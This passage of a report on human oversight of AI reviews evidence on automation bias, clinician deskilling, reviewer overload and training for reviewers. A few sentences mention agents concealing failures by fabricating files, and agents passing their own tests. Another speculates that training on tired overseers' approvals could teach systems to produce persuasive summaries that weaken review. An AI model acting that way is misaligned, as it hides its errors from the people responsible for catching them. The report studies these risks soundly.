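Kahn and colleagues also report that both cadets and the public rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which they describe as algorithm aversion. That figure is probably weak evidence of aversion. The study counted correct advice as rejected whenever someone didn't switch to it, and the totals suggest that this includes people who had agreed with the AI from the start. The cadets' results cover 516 rounds, which is about the total number of easier rounds in which 236 people would have received AI advice. The advice would have been correct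 in around 258 of these, and the study counts 229 of them as rejections. But the cadets got 77% of the practice aircraft right, so they would already have had the right answer in most of those rounds.

The mammogram experiment gives a more useful estimate. Radiologists at every level of experience chose the wrong category for about 18% to 20% of the mammograms on which the AI was right. The very experienced readers caught many more of the AI's errors than the inexperienced ones, but were hardly better at accepting its correct suggestions. Among the residents, however, juniors went wrong after 23% of correct AI estimates and seniors after only 9%.

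An older study suggests that wrong advice can also harm skilled reviewers. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites work by Povyakalo and colleagues on a computer aid for reading mammograms. They grouped readers by measured skill at telling cancers from healthy scans, not by experience. The aid raised the share of cancers that the least skilled readers found by 1.6 percentage points and lowered the share that the six most skilled readers found by 14.5 points.

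One explanation is that skilled readers have more correct answers to lose. An aid that fails to mark a cancer can harm only a reader who would otherwise have found it, and a correct prompt helps most when the reader would otherwise have missed the cancer. So a skilled reader might resist each piece of wrong advice better than a novice and still lose more correct answers overall. Luck may also have exaggerated the result. If the researchers ranked the readers using the same readings they used to measure the aid's effect, some of the top six would have ranked there partly by luck and would have scored worse with the aid even if it had no effect.

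If this pattern is real, a department that gives its AI tool only to junior staff would benefit from it, but would also take a risk, because junior readers are the most easily misled by the tool's false alarms. The department would need to know which of the tool's errors are more common to tell whether the benefit would outweigh the risk.

### Experts at their own work

Many experiments on automation bias test people who have little reason to try. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared studies that found automation bias with studies that did not. Many of the studies that found it paid online crowd workers to do unfamiliar tasks, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Others tested experts, but on tasks outside their normal work. Three studies found much weaker automation bias when experts did their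 own kind of work, and four found none.

Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that people with no stake in the answer do the minimum and accept what the AI says. That is plausible for a crowd worker who earns more by finishing sooner. But seven studies are a small basis for concluding that experts don't share this bias, and the tasks differed in other ways too. Most of the studies that found the bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than checking a fact about the present.

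The mammogram experiment doesn't fit the pattern well. Its participants were radiologists doing a radiologist's task, and wrong suggestions still cut their accuracy sharply. They knew that their mistakes wouldn't harm any patients, and they might have looked harder in a clinic. But a busy clinic also has interruptions and a queue of unread scans, and these experiments don't show whether the greater care or the greater pressure would affect accuracy more.

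### How often the AI is wrong

The AI was wrong far more often in these experiments than any hospital would tolerate. It was wrong on 30% of the main set of mammograms, in about half of the residents' cases, and in half of its advice to the cadets. Half of the aneurysm scans contained a false alarm. Researchers use high error rates so that each participant sees enough errors to study without reviewing too many cases. If an AI were wrong 1% of the time, a radiologist would have to read about 1,200 mammograms to see 12 errors.

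A high error rate in an experiment can distort the results in either direction. People who see many mistakes may become suspicious and catch more of them than they would at work. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If that is right, reviewers of a good clinical system may catch an even smaller share of its errors than the readers in the mammogram experiment did.

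But a more accurate system also gives reviewers fewer errors to miss. If the inexperienced mammogram readers behaved the same way with an AI that was wrong only 5% of the time, they would be right about 77% of the time, up from 62%. They would get about 4% of mammograms wrong after bad advice and another 19% wrong despite good advice. A hospital with a very accurate system could therefore overlook the larger source of error if it worried only about automation bias.

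Disease is also much more common in experiments than in practice. For example, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used equal numbers of mammograms from women with cancer and healthy women to test how high prevalence affects radiologists. Ordinary screening finds about five cancers per 1,000 women. A radiologist who expects cancer in half the mammograms may need less evidence to report it, which would increase both false alarms and cancers found.

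For rare diseases, experiments may contain too few false alarms. About 2% of people have a cerebral aneurysm. If a tool found 95% of aneurysms and wrongly flagged 10% of healthy people, 1,000 scans would produce 19 true alarms and 98 false ones. In the aneurysm study, half of the scans had a false alarm and the other half had only true findings. Radiologists who see about five false alarms for every true one may become much better at dismissing the false ones, or may start to dismiss the true ones as well.

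Large trials in real clinics avoid these distortions, but they measure how well doctors and AI perform together rather than how wrong advice affects individual doctors. The strongest evidence in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, includes a Swedish screening trial of 105,934 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and had 44% less screen reading to do.

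Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. That seems right about the size of the harm, but the trial's overall results can't rule the harm out, because a screening programme can find more cancers in total while its least skilled radiologists accept most of the AI's mistakes.

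## Why overseers lose skill or fall behind the system

A hospital can test how many errors its reviewers catch, but that number can fall later even if the same people stay in the job. Reviewers may lose skills they no longer practice because an AI system now does the work, which is known as deskilling. Errors may become so rare, or outputs so numerous, that reviewers stop looking closely. The system may also be given work that none of them can check.

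### Skills that go unused

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, described the problem of lost practice in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers automate a process because they consider human operators unreliable, but leave operators the tasks they cannot automate. Operators still have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

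Operators need practice to take over from an automated system, but automation removes that practice. An operator who has spent years watching a plant run itself will control it more clumsily, and remember what to do more slowly, than one who runs it every day. Operators who only watch also lack the up-to-date picture of the plant that people build up while controlling it. Yet they usually have to take over when something unusual happens, which demands more skill than normal running. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

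A radiologist who checks the output of an AI tool that flags bleeds may keep some skills and lose others. Dismissing false alarms every day gives them practice in telling a calcification from fresh blood. But if they only glance at the scans the tool has cleared, they get little practice in searching an unmarked scan, which is the skill they need when the tool misses a bleed.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

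The best-known evidence of deskilling from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers, but the rate doesn't measure how often a doctor misses adenomas, because nobody knows how many patients had them.

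Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using an AI tool in late 2021. The tool marks possible growths on the screen. The centres used it only on some days, so doctors still did some examinations without it. In the three months before the tool arrived, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without the tool (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

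Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. Even with the tool on, their detection rate was 25.3%, down from 28.4% before it was introduced, although after adjustment for differences between patients this gap could be due to chance. A study that compared colonoscopies with and without the tool only after its introduction would have found that it helped. Budzyń and colleagues therefore suspect that some randomised trials exaggerate the benefit of AI, because the doctors working without it have already come to depend on it.

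The study compared two periods and had no group of doctors who never used AI, so other changes at the same time could have contributed to the fall. For example, Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but the study had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting each bowel, so it can't rule out that busier doctors hurried. Rates also fell the most at the centres where they had started highest, which is what would happen if those centres' rates in the first three months were high by chance.

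Three months also seems too short for people with decades of practice to forget what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. That would be a change in attention more than in knowledge, and might be easier to reverse.

In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors had reallocated their skills. When a tool reliably spots growths, doctors may spend less effort on spotting them and more on exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding what to do next. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Their point is fair for medical care as a whole, but a human-in-the-loop safeguard depends on those abilities. In their reply, the Polish researchers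 described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for better trials.

Two later studies found no decline. One of them, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had an AI tool, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days at the time their unaided work got worse, so the decline may disappear once the tool is gone.

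The second study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025), makes that explanation less convincing. It followed a Japanese centre for three years after the centre installed AI in half its examination rooms. As in Poland, doctors worked both with and without the tool, yet their unaided detection rate did not fall, and those who started with high rates continued to improve. However, ordinary learning over three years could have hidden some loss of skill, and the centre did not assign patients at random.

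However, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the journal, notes that in the same Japanese data, doctors found large adenomas and invasive cancers more often in the examinations without AI. The rate of invasive cancer was more than twice as high. The letter suggests that the tool may distract doctors by drawing their attention to tiny growths. If so, the tool harms their work while it is switched on, which is a different problem from deskilling.

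None of this refutes the Polish result. The confidence interval for the experienced Norwegian doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. But the evidence is too mixed to predict whether other reviewers will lose skill, or how much. Hospitals still have reason to keep measuring how well doctors work with the AI switched off, because a loss would not show in results with it on.

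### Experts who never did the junior work

Bainbridge also expected the next generation of overseers to lack the experience of the first, who had run plants by hand before watching over automated ones. Junior radiologists learn to read difficult scans by reading many ordinary ones, and junior programmers learn by fixing many small bugs. If AI takes over such work, the supply of skilled reviewers can shrink even if current reviewers keep their skills.

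*Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* uses the term "never-skilling" for the risk that trainees who skip the struggle of making their own diagnoses may never form a sound understanding of disease. *Ontological deskilling* describes what is lost as repetition, correction and consolidation. Both accounts of how people learn are plausible, but they rest on argument rather than measurement.

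In the Norwegian trial, seven less experienced doctors found growths in 31.9% of examinations before they had the tool, 39.5% while they used it, and 36.3% after it was removed. The difference between the first and last figures was not statistically significant. The tool helped the doctors find growths, but their skill without it did not clearly improve or decline. This evidence is limited, because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. All seven had also done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, and the Japanese study left out examinations by novices, so neither study shows what happens to people who learn with AI from their first day.

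This kind of decline would show up slowly in a team's average. Suppose ten reviewers each catch 90% of errors, and every year one of them retires and is replaced by someone who catches 60%. The average falls to 87% after one year and 75% after five. But if each reviewer covers a separate site, patients at one site get weaker review from the first year. If nobody notices the decline until the average reaches 75%, half of the reviewers who could have taught the newcomers have already left.

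### When errors become rare

Reviewers can keep all their skills and still catch fewer errors. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial in small steps and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour. Bainbridge drew on this kind of research when she wrote that even a motivated person can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it.

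Rarity also causes people to miss problems when they aren't tired. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe measured this in 2013 by slipping 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a hospital's screening service. They spread the cases over nine months so that cancer remained rare. The service's radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the women had cancer, they missed 12%. Some of the difference may come from the change of setting.

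Laboratory studies suggest that when targets are rare, people demand stronger evidence before they report one and give up searching sooner, so they miss a larger share of them. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Reducing an AI system's errors could therefore make its reviewers worse at catching the ones that remain.

A more accurate system may still be worth having even if its reviewers miss a larger share of its errors. Suppose the system's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, and its reviewers' miss rate rises from 12% to 30%, as in the mammogram study. Per 1,000 outputs, missed errors fall from 12 to three, but a hospital that assumed its reviewers would perform as before would expect about one. Reviewers who demand more evidence also make fewer wrongful overrides, as they should under the break-even condition when a system gets more accurate.

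### More work than reviewers can read

AI can also produce outputs faster than people can check them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set out in June 2025 to double engineers' output with AI. Output meant the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before merging them into the product. The company did not limit spending on AI tools.

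By April 2026, the average developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2, and the typical change had grown from 35 lines to 61. The company's total changes had roughly tripled while the number of reviewers had grown by half, so each reviewer's load had doubled.

The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Because the total number of changes had tripled, the number without human review grew about ninefold. The share of changes with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at around half. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, but roughly doubled their approvals without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed capacity for detailed review and to have approved the rest without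 close review, though some of these approvals may have followed a careful reading.

Despite this, the share of changes the company merged stayed roughly flat, and the share it later undid fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. He and his colleagues take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right.

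These figures are much weaker evidence about the quality of review. A reviewer who finds a bug usually asks the author to fix it, and the corrected change is then merged. Reviewers could therefore catch half as many bugs as before without altering the merge rate. The revert rate includes only faults that somebody noticed and chose to undo, so it excludes undiscovered security holes and code that will be hard to maintain. Bug fixes per developer also grew faster than changes overall (2.6 times against 1.8), but the company's records don't show whether the bugs were old or came from the new AI-written code.

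The flat rates fit several explanations. The AI reviewers may have caught what humans used to catch, or the AI-written code may have contained fewer errors. Human review may never have caught many errors, in which case the company lost little by reducing it. Or errors may be building up undetected. The company could plant errors in the code and see which ones reviewers catch, which could help it tell these explanations apart.

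Evidence from other projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor. Among the heaviest users of automation, called "fleet operators" in the paper, fewer than 30% of changes got human review. But this group's rate was only about 50% even before coding agents arrived, so the agents can't explain all of the difference from other contributors.

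*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source changes made by a person with AI were closed without explicit review. By contrast, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that the median project reviews almost everything it merges, whether a human or an agent wrote it. Projects that skip review do so more often for agents' changes to tests (69%) than for agents' bug fixes (25%), which suggests that they save their attention for riskier changes. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), changes from four of five agents drew more comments than human changes, but all five agents' changes merged faster.

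The studies may disagree partly because they count different things. A median across projects gives a small, careful project the same weight as a huge one. Most projects could review nearly everything while a few very busy ones let through large amounts of AI-written code unreviewed. For people who use the software, a count of changes matters more than a median across projects, because they depend on how much of the code somebody checked.

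### Work beyond any available reviewer

Someone overseeing an AI agent on a long task may lack both the time to review its work and the knowledge to understand it. Adding reviewers would solve the first problem, but not the second if none of them understands the work either. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They relied on the agent especially heavily in programming languages they didn't know well. Agents can also conceal failures, for example by fabricating a file they couldn't find, and a reviewer who reads only the agent's summary won't discover this.

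Mathematics is an extreme case. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). A specialist can take weeks to check a single research paper, and for some results, only a handful of people in the world could do it.

Raising the weakest reviewer's skill does little for work like this. In the earlier example, nine reviewers catch 90% of errors and the tenth catches 40%, with one reviewer per output. If those rates apply only to errors that people can recognise, and nobody can recognise half of the system's errors, the team catches 42.5% of all errors. Bringing the tenth reviewer up to 90% would raise that to 45%. An automatic check that found half of the errors nobody can recognise would raise it from 42.5% to 67.5%.

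Many of OpenAI's manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a computer language for writing mathematics so precisely that a program can check every step. Fatigue and persuasive explanations don't affect the program. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims. If a definition accidentally describes something that can't exist, Lean will accept any claim about it, however absurd. But reading a statement takes far less time than checking a long proof, and more people can do it. The manuscripts without Lean proofs still need ordinary review. OpenAI has said that these results could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

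Most work has no equivalent of Lean, because nobody can state in formal terms what makes a diagnosis or a sentencing decision correct. Testing is often the next best option. A manager who can't read code can still run a payroll program on last month's hours and compare the results with what people were paid. This works when a correct result is easier to recognise than to produce. However, a test covers only the cases someone thought to include. If an agent misunderstands the task and also writes the tests, its code may pass all of them.

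A reviewer who can't follow a whole task may still be able to oversee it by checking each step. If an agent's task has 100 steps, each 99% reliable, it succeeds only 37% of the time. If a reviewer can check each step separately and correct 90% of the errors, the success rate rises to about 90%. But a reviewer who wrongly objects to 2% of correct steps will interrupt each task about twice. Only about one step in 100 will be wrong, and people start to miss errors when they are that rare. Even if every step is correct, the result may not be what the user wanted.

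Using a second AI as the reviewer, as He and colleagues' company did, is different from using a proof checker. An AI reviewer can read far more than a person and may recognise errors that people can't. But it can also be wrong, and if its training resembles that of the AI that wrote the code, it may miss the same errors. Organisations need to measure the share of errors it catches, as they would for a person.

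### Does overseeing AI damage the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues take the strongest position on lost skill. They apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who hand work to agents get less practice in gathering and questioning evidence, so they become less able to judge what the agents do.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a potential feedback loop that could spread the damage to the AI. Developers often train systems on users' reactions and may count an approval as a success. A tired overseer approves things quickly, especially when they come with a confident, easily skimmed summary. Training on those approvals would teach the system to produce more such summaries, making careful review even less likely. The danger is real in principle, but they don't show that it has happened.

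They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas with an agent, the user authorises actions in a plan already under way. That difference makes adapting harder, though it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

Much of their evidence comes from other kinds of automation, self-reports and short experiments. They cite early findings of weaker brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. This suggests that people are less engaged while using one, but it doesn't establish that they later become worse at checking its work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on oversight either uses artificial tasks or is largely conceptual. The colonoscopy studies did measure doctors at work, but their results conflict.

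To test the claim directly, researchers would need to measure what share of errors the same people catch before and after months of overseeing agents, and to separate lost ability from lack of time. The reviewers He and colleagues studied may be as skilled as ever and still catch fewer errors because each has twice as much to read. Mitchell and colleagues' warning that agents leave people less able to follow what is going on is easier to defend, since that can happen without any loss of skill. A company with that problem would gain little from retraining its reviewers unless it also gave them fewer changes to check or more time to check them.

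## What training changes

Training can help only when reviewers miss errors for reasons they can learn to overcome. A hospital could train its radiologists to read scans better, give them AI-literacy training, which teaches how AI systems work and where they go wrong, or have them practise catching an AI tool's actual errors.

Each type of training should improve different steps of a review. Subject training should mostly help reviewers judge whether an output is wrong, though it also helps them notice errors. AI-literacy training should help them notice errors by teaching them which outputs need closer checking. Practice on actual errors should make reviewers check more carefully and hesitate less before objecting. Training helps less with the last step, acting in time, if the job leaves too little time.

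A course can also make reviewers more suspicious without making them better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones. The hypothetical reviewer in the earlier example caught 60% of errors and wrongly overrode 2% of correct outputs, which left 5.8% of outputs wrong when the system's error rate was 10%. Suppose a course full of warnings about AI raises the catch rate to 70% and the wrongful override rate to 4%. The share of outputs that end up wrong then rises to 6.6%, while the reviewer's ability, measured as *d*′, is still about 2.3. An organisation therefore has to test people on correct outputs as well as wrong ones to find out whether training works.

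### Training in the subject

Wrong AI estimates misled the junior breast-imaging residents described earlier far more than the senior ones. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues estimated that the seniors' odds of error were about a tenth of the juniors' (odds ratio 0.09). The study included only 20 residents, so the true effect could be much smaller.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) found a smaller advantage when it compared tutors with online crowdworkers on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong answer without explaining it, the tutors were also wrong 66% of the time and the crowdworkers 75.5%. The two groups did not differ significantly on the same questions without AI, so the tutors' advantage seems to have been in resisting bad advice. But when the AI explained its reasoning in text, the groups again did not differ significantly.

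Both comparisons are between people who differ by years of training or by occupation, so they don't show what a hospital or border agency could achieve by sending its existing staff on a course.

### Courses in comparing faces

Passport offices, police forces and border agencies send staff on courses in comparing faces, and many treat attendance as evidence of competence. In *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?* (2019), Towler, Kemp and colleagues reviewed eleven of these courses and tested four. All eleven taught facial anatomy and feature-by-feature comparison. Fewer than half mentioned that the task is difficult, and only one cited research to support any of what it taught.

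Trainees decided whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, before and after a course. A comparison group did the same tests but took a course that was unrelated or already known not to work. Two one-hour online courses, tested on 60 students, made no measurable difference.

A half-day course also did not improve accuracy among 204 staff at an Australian government agency, who had done the job for seven years on average. About half had taken a similar course before, but the 99 who had not showed no improvement either. Even so, 93% of the trainees believed they had become more accurate, compared with 31% of a comparison group who took a course on resolving conflicts.

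A three-day course for a British police service did slightly better. Its 32 trainees improved on a standard test with good photographs, scoring 93% after the course. They did not improve on pairs that resembled their real cases, in which one photograph was often a poor-quality image such as a CCTV still. They scored 72% on those pairs after the course, compared with 71% for students in the comparison group. With 32 trainees, the study could have missed a modest gain, but the results on this test were 12 times more likely if the course had no effect than if it had one.

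The trainees worked without AI, so these tests measured their skill at the subject, not at overseeing a machine. Towler and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which passport officers looked for a person among faces that recognition software had picked out, as they do every day to find fraudulent applications. The officers made errors in more than half of their decisions, about the same as untrained novices. A face-matching system that relies on such officers to correct its errors has a weak safeguard, even if they are all certified.

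A course that doesn't work may also do harm if people believe it worked. An officer who feels more accurate may see less reason to ask a colleague for a second opinion, and a manager may see less reason to test a team that has completed the course.

### Courses in AI literacy

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. A randomly selected half had access to the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About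 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors.

Three other physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. Participants given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points.

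That average probably understates how much a wrong recommendation lowered scores, because the group with flawed advice still had sound advice on three cases. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. The preprint also reports that physicians' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the group with error-free advice and 76.1% in the group with flawed advice. On the same assumption, the trained physicians still chose the correct diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with wrong advice. Some of them never looked at the advice, so this figure doesn't measure how often they caught the errors.

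Twenty hours of training did not make these physicians immune to wrong advice. Whether it made them more resistant is unknown, because everyone in the trial was trained. FindATrial's *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis*, a copy of the trial's registration, lists at least ten hours of such training as an entry requirement. If untrained physicians would have lost 25 points, compared with the 14 these physicians lost, the training helped considerably. If they would have lost only ten, it did harm, perhaps by making physicians more willing to trust the model. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign both the training and the flawed advice.

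The trial may not have measured automation bias, because nobody in it received the same errors from a human source. Doctors would presumably also do worse if a colleague or a textbook misled them. This is a fair objection to the claim that the physicians deferred to a machine because it was a machine. It is a weaker objection to the claim about safety, since a misdiagnosed patient is no better off if a textbook would have misled the doctor too.

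The objection does matter for choosing what kind of training to give. If physicians trust AI too much, teaching them its limits could correct that. If they tend to accept any plausible account of a case, they may need more medical knowledge, or practice in reaching their own diagnosis before reading another.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* also could not measure the effect of training, because all 60 physicians in the trial had already had AI training. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested nudges instead of training.

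Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and can't do. The students then ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after consulting a chatbot. Even after the lecture, 26 students became less accurate with the chatbot's help, while 65 became more accurate. No group skipped the lecture, so the lecture's effect is unknown.

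Hayden and colleagues also conclude that the students did not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence. Students whose accuracy improved and those whose accuracy got worse both rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. That evidence is weak, because the students were rating how much the AI influenced them, not whether the influence was good. Both groups may have correctly reported that the AI had changed their minds.

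### Practice on a system's failures

The best comparisons of people with and without a particular kind of training come from simulated process control. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment in which 23 engineering students ran the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. An automated aid alerted them to faults, diagnosed them and recommended repairs. The students could check the aid against tank levels, gas flows and other readings.

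The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For about half of them, it missed two of ten faults during training. The experimenter gave these students feedback on the faults they had detected, to make sure they knew about the misses. For the rest, the aid worked perfectly throughout training.

In the main session, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard a warning, 80% failed to notice the tenth fault before the system reached a dangerous state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. Before the tenth fault, the students who had experienced misses had also checked the readings about a third more often while the aid reported nothing wrong.

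The advantage was gone by the next miss, three faults later, which 22% of the warned students and 18% of the others overlooked. The warned students seem to have learned from one real miss what the others had learned in training. In the simulation, an overlooked fault soon pushes the readings far out of range, so people are likely to discover it, whereas a radiologist may never hear about a missed bleed. Even in the simulation, most of the warned students needed a failure to learn from, and in a hospital that failure could kill a patient.

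Practice with missed faults did not help the students recognise a wrong diagnosis. The aid misdiagnosed the last fault, and 74% of the students, with roughly equal numbers from both groups, ordered the useless repair it recommended. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite result. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but didn't look at the readings any more often when the aid reported no fault. By the same logic, a radiologist who practises only on an AI tool's false alarms may be no better prepared for the bleeds it misses.

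In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested whether 88 students would follow an automated aid's wrong diagnoses. The students first had to pass a test of diagnosing faults without the aid, and the researchers told them always to check its diagnoses. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. At the end, it gave all of them a wrong diagnosis. Two of the 44 students who had seen the early failure followed this final diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who hadn't. Those who had seen the early failure also checked more of the relevant readings (97% against 92%) and didn't take significantly longer to do so.

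*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier research, concludes that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Training can still have some effect, since seeing a single failure reduced the number of misled students from nine to two. But these numbers are small, and the comparison covers only wrong diagnoses, so it doesn't show whether the students who had seen a failure also rejected more of the correct ones.

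Of the eleven students who accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis at the end, five had called up every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Four of those five couldn't correctly report what they had seen. A course that only taught people which screens to open could therefore leave them just as easy to mislead.

### What feedback and repetition add

The students in these simulations saw realistic failures and got immediate feedback, since the alarm stayed on when they ordered the wrong repair. The experiments can't separate the effect of seeing failures from the effect of the feedback, but a failure that nobody points out would probably teach very little.

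Feedback alone isn't enough. All eleven of the face-comparison courses that Towler and colleagues reviewed included practical exercises with feedback, but the short ones they tested didn't improve accuracy. An hour or half a day may allow too few examples. Diagnosing spacecraft faults and comparing faces may also require people to learn different things. The spacecraft students could already diagnose faults, at least in the second experiment, so they mainly had to learn to check the aid. The face-comparison trainees were already looking at both photographs and couldn't tell whether the faces matched. If that explanation is right, practice with a few realistic failures can make capable people more careful, but it won't teach people a skill they lack.

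There is even less evidence that repetition without feedback improves accuracy. Towler and colleagues found no study in which accuracy rose with years in the job among staff who compare many faces quickly, such as those at a border. Forensic facial examiners, who compare faces slowly and get mentoring from senior colleagues, outperform novices. Mentoring and feedback may be the reason, but examiners may also have started with more talent or motivation.

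*When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of how security professionals detect fake IDs, recommends practice with feedback on both forged documents and people using a false identity. It also recommends training with varied photographs, including different pictures of the same person, because real faces vary more than passport photographs do. This advice also makes sense for AI oversight, since reviewers need to see different kinds of error and enough correct outputs to compare them with. An organisation that follows it should still test whether its course works.

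### How long the effect lasts

Reichenbach and colleagues followed some of their students through a two-hour session. Those who had seen the aid fail early trusted it less at first, and their trust recovered after it made about 20 correct diagnoses. Even then, they kept checking more thoroughly than the other group, which suggests that a habit of checking can outlast the distrust that started it.

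A reviewer's job involves far more than two hours and 20 correct diagnoses. If an AI system is wrong 1% of the time, a reviewer will see about 99 correct outputs for every error, and may see several hundred between errors. The mammogram studies suggest that people also search less thoroughly when errors are rare. The face-comparison tests took place immediately after the courses, or the next day for the three-day course, so they don't show whether even the small improvements lasted. None of these experiments supports the common practice of training reviewers once and assuming they stay trained. Each organisation would have to retest its reviewers to find out how often they need to practise again.

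### Weak and strong reviewers

It is unclear whether training brings weak reviewers closer to strong ones. The spacecraft experiments compared groups of students with and without practice, but didn't show whether the weaker students in each group gained more. In Hayden and colleagues' study, the weakest medical students gained the most from using the chatbot, but not necessarily from the lecture. They also had the most room to improve, and some had probably been unlucky on their first attempt.

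Working with a better reviewer may help more. Towler and colleagues cite research by Dowsett and Burton in which people who were poor at comparing faces did better on later tests after making decisions together with people who were good at it. A radiology department could try this by having its weakest reader go through cases with its best one.

Giving everyone the same course might leave much of the gap between strong and weak reviewers in place. If the course prevented a quarter of each reviewer's misses, the nine strong reviewers in the invented team of ten would go from catching 90% of errors to 92.5%, and the weak one from 40% to 55%. The gap would narrow from 50 points to 37.5, but the weak reviewer would still miss six times as many errors as a strong colleague with the same caseload.

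A course chosen for the weak reviewer could do much more if it addressed the step where they fail. The reviewer in the earlier example, who judged errors well but was reluctant to object, would gain far more from practicing objecting than from being taught more about the subject, as long as they didn't also start objecting to correct outputs.

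## Checklists and other review procedures

Review procedures can help reviewers catch more errors without making the reviewers more skilled. An organisation might provide a checklist, ask for the reviewer's own answer before showing the AI's, attach warnings to doubtful outputs, or hide those outputs. Such procedures should help most when reviewers could find an error but skip the step that would reveal it, and least when they can't recognise an error even while looking at it.

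### What a checklist can do

Suppose a junior lawyer has to check a memo that an AI system has written about a client's dispute. An invented checklist for the task might have seven items:

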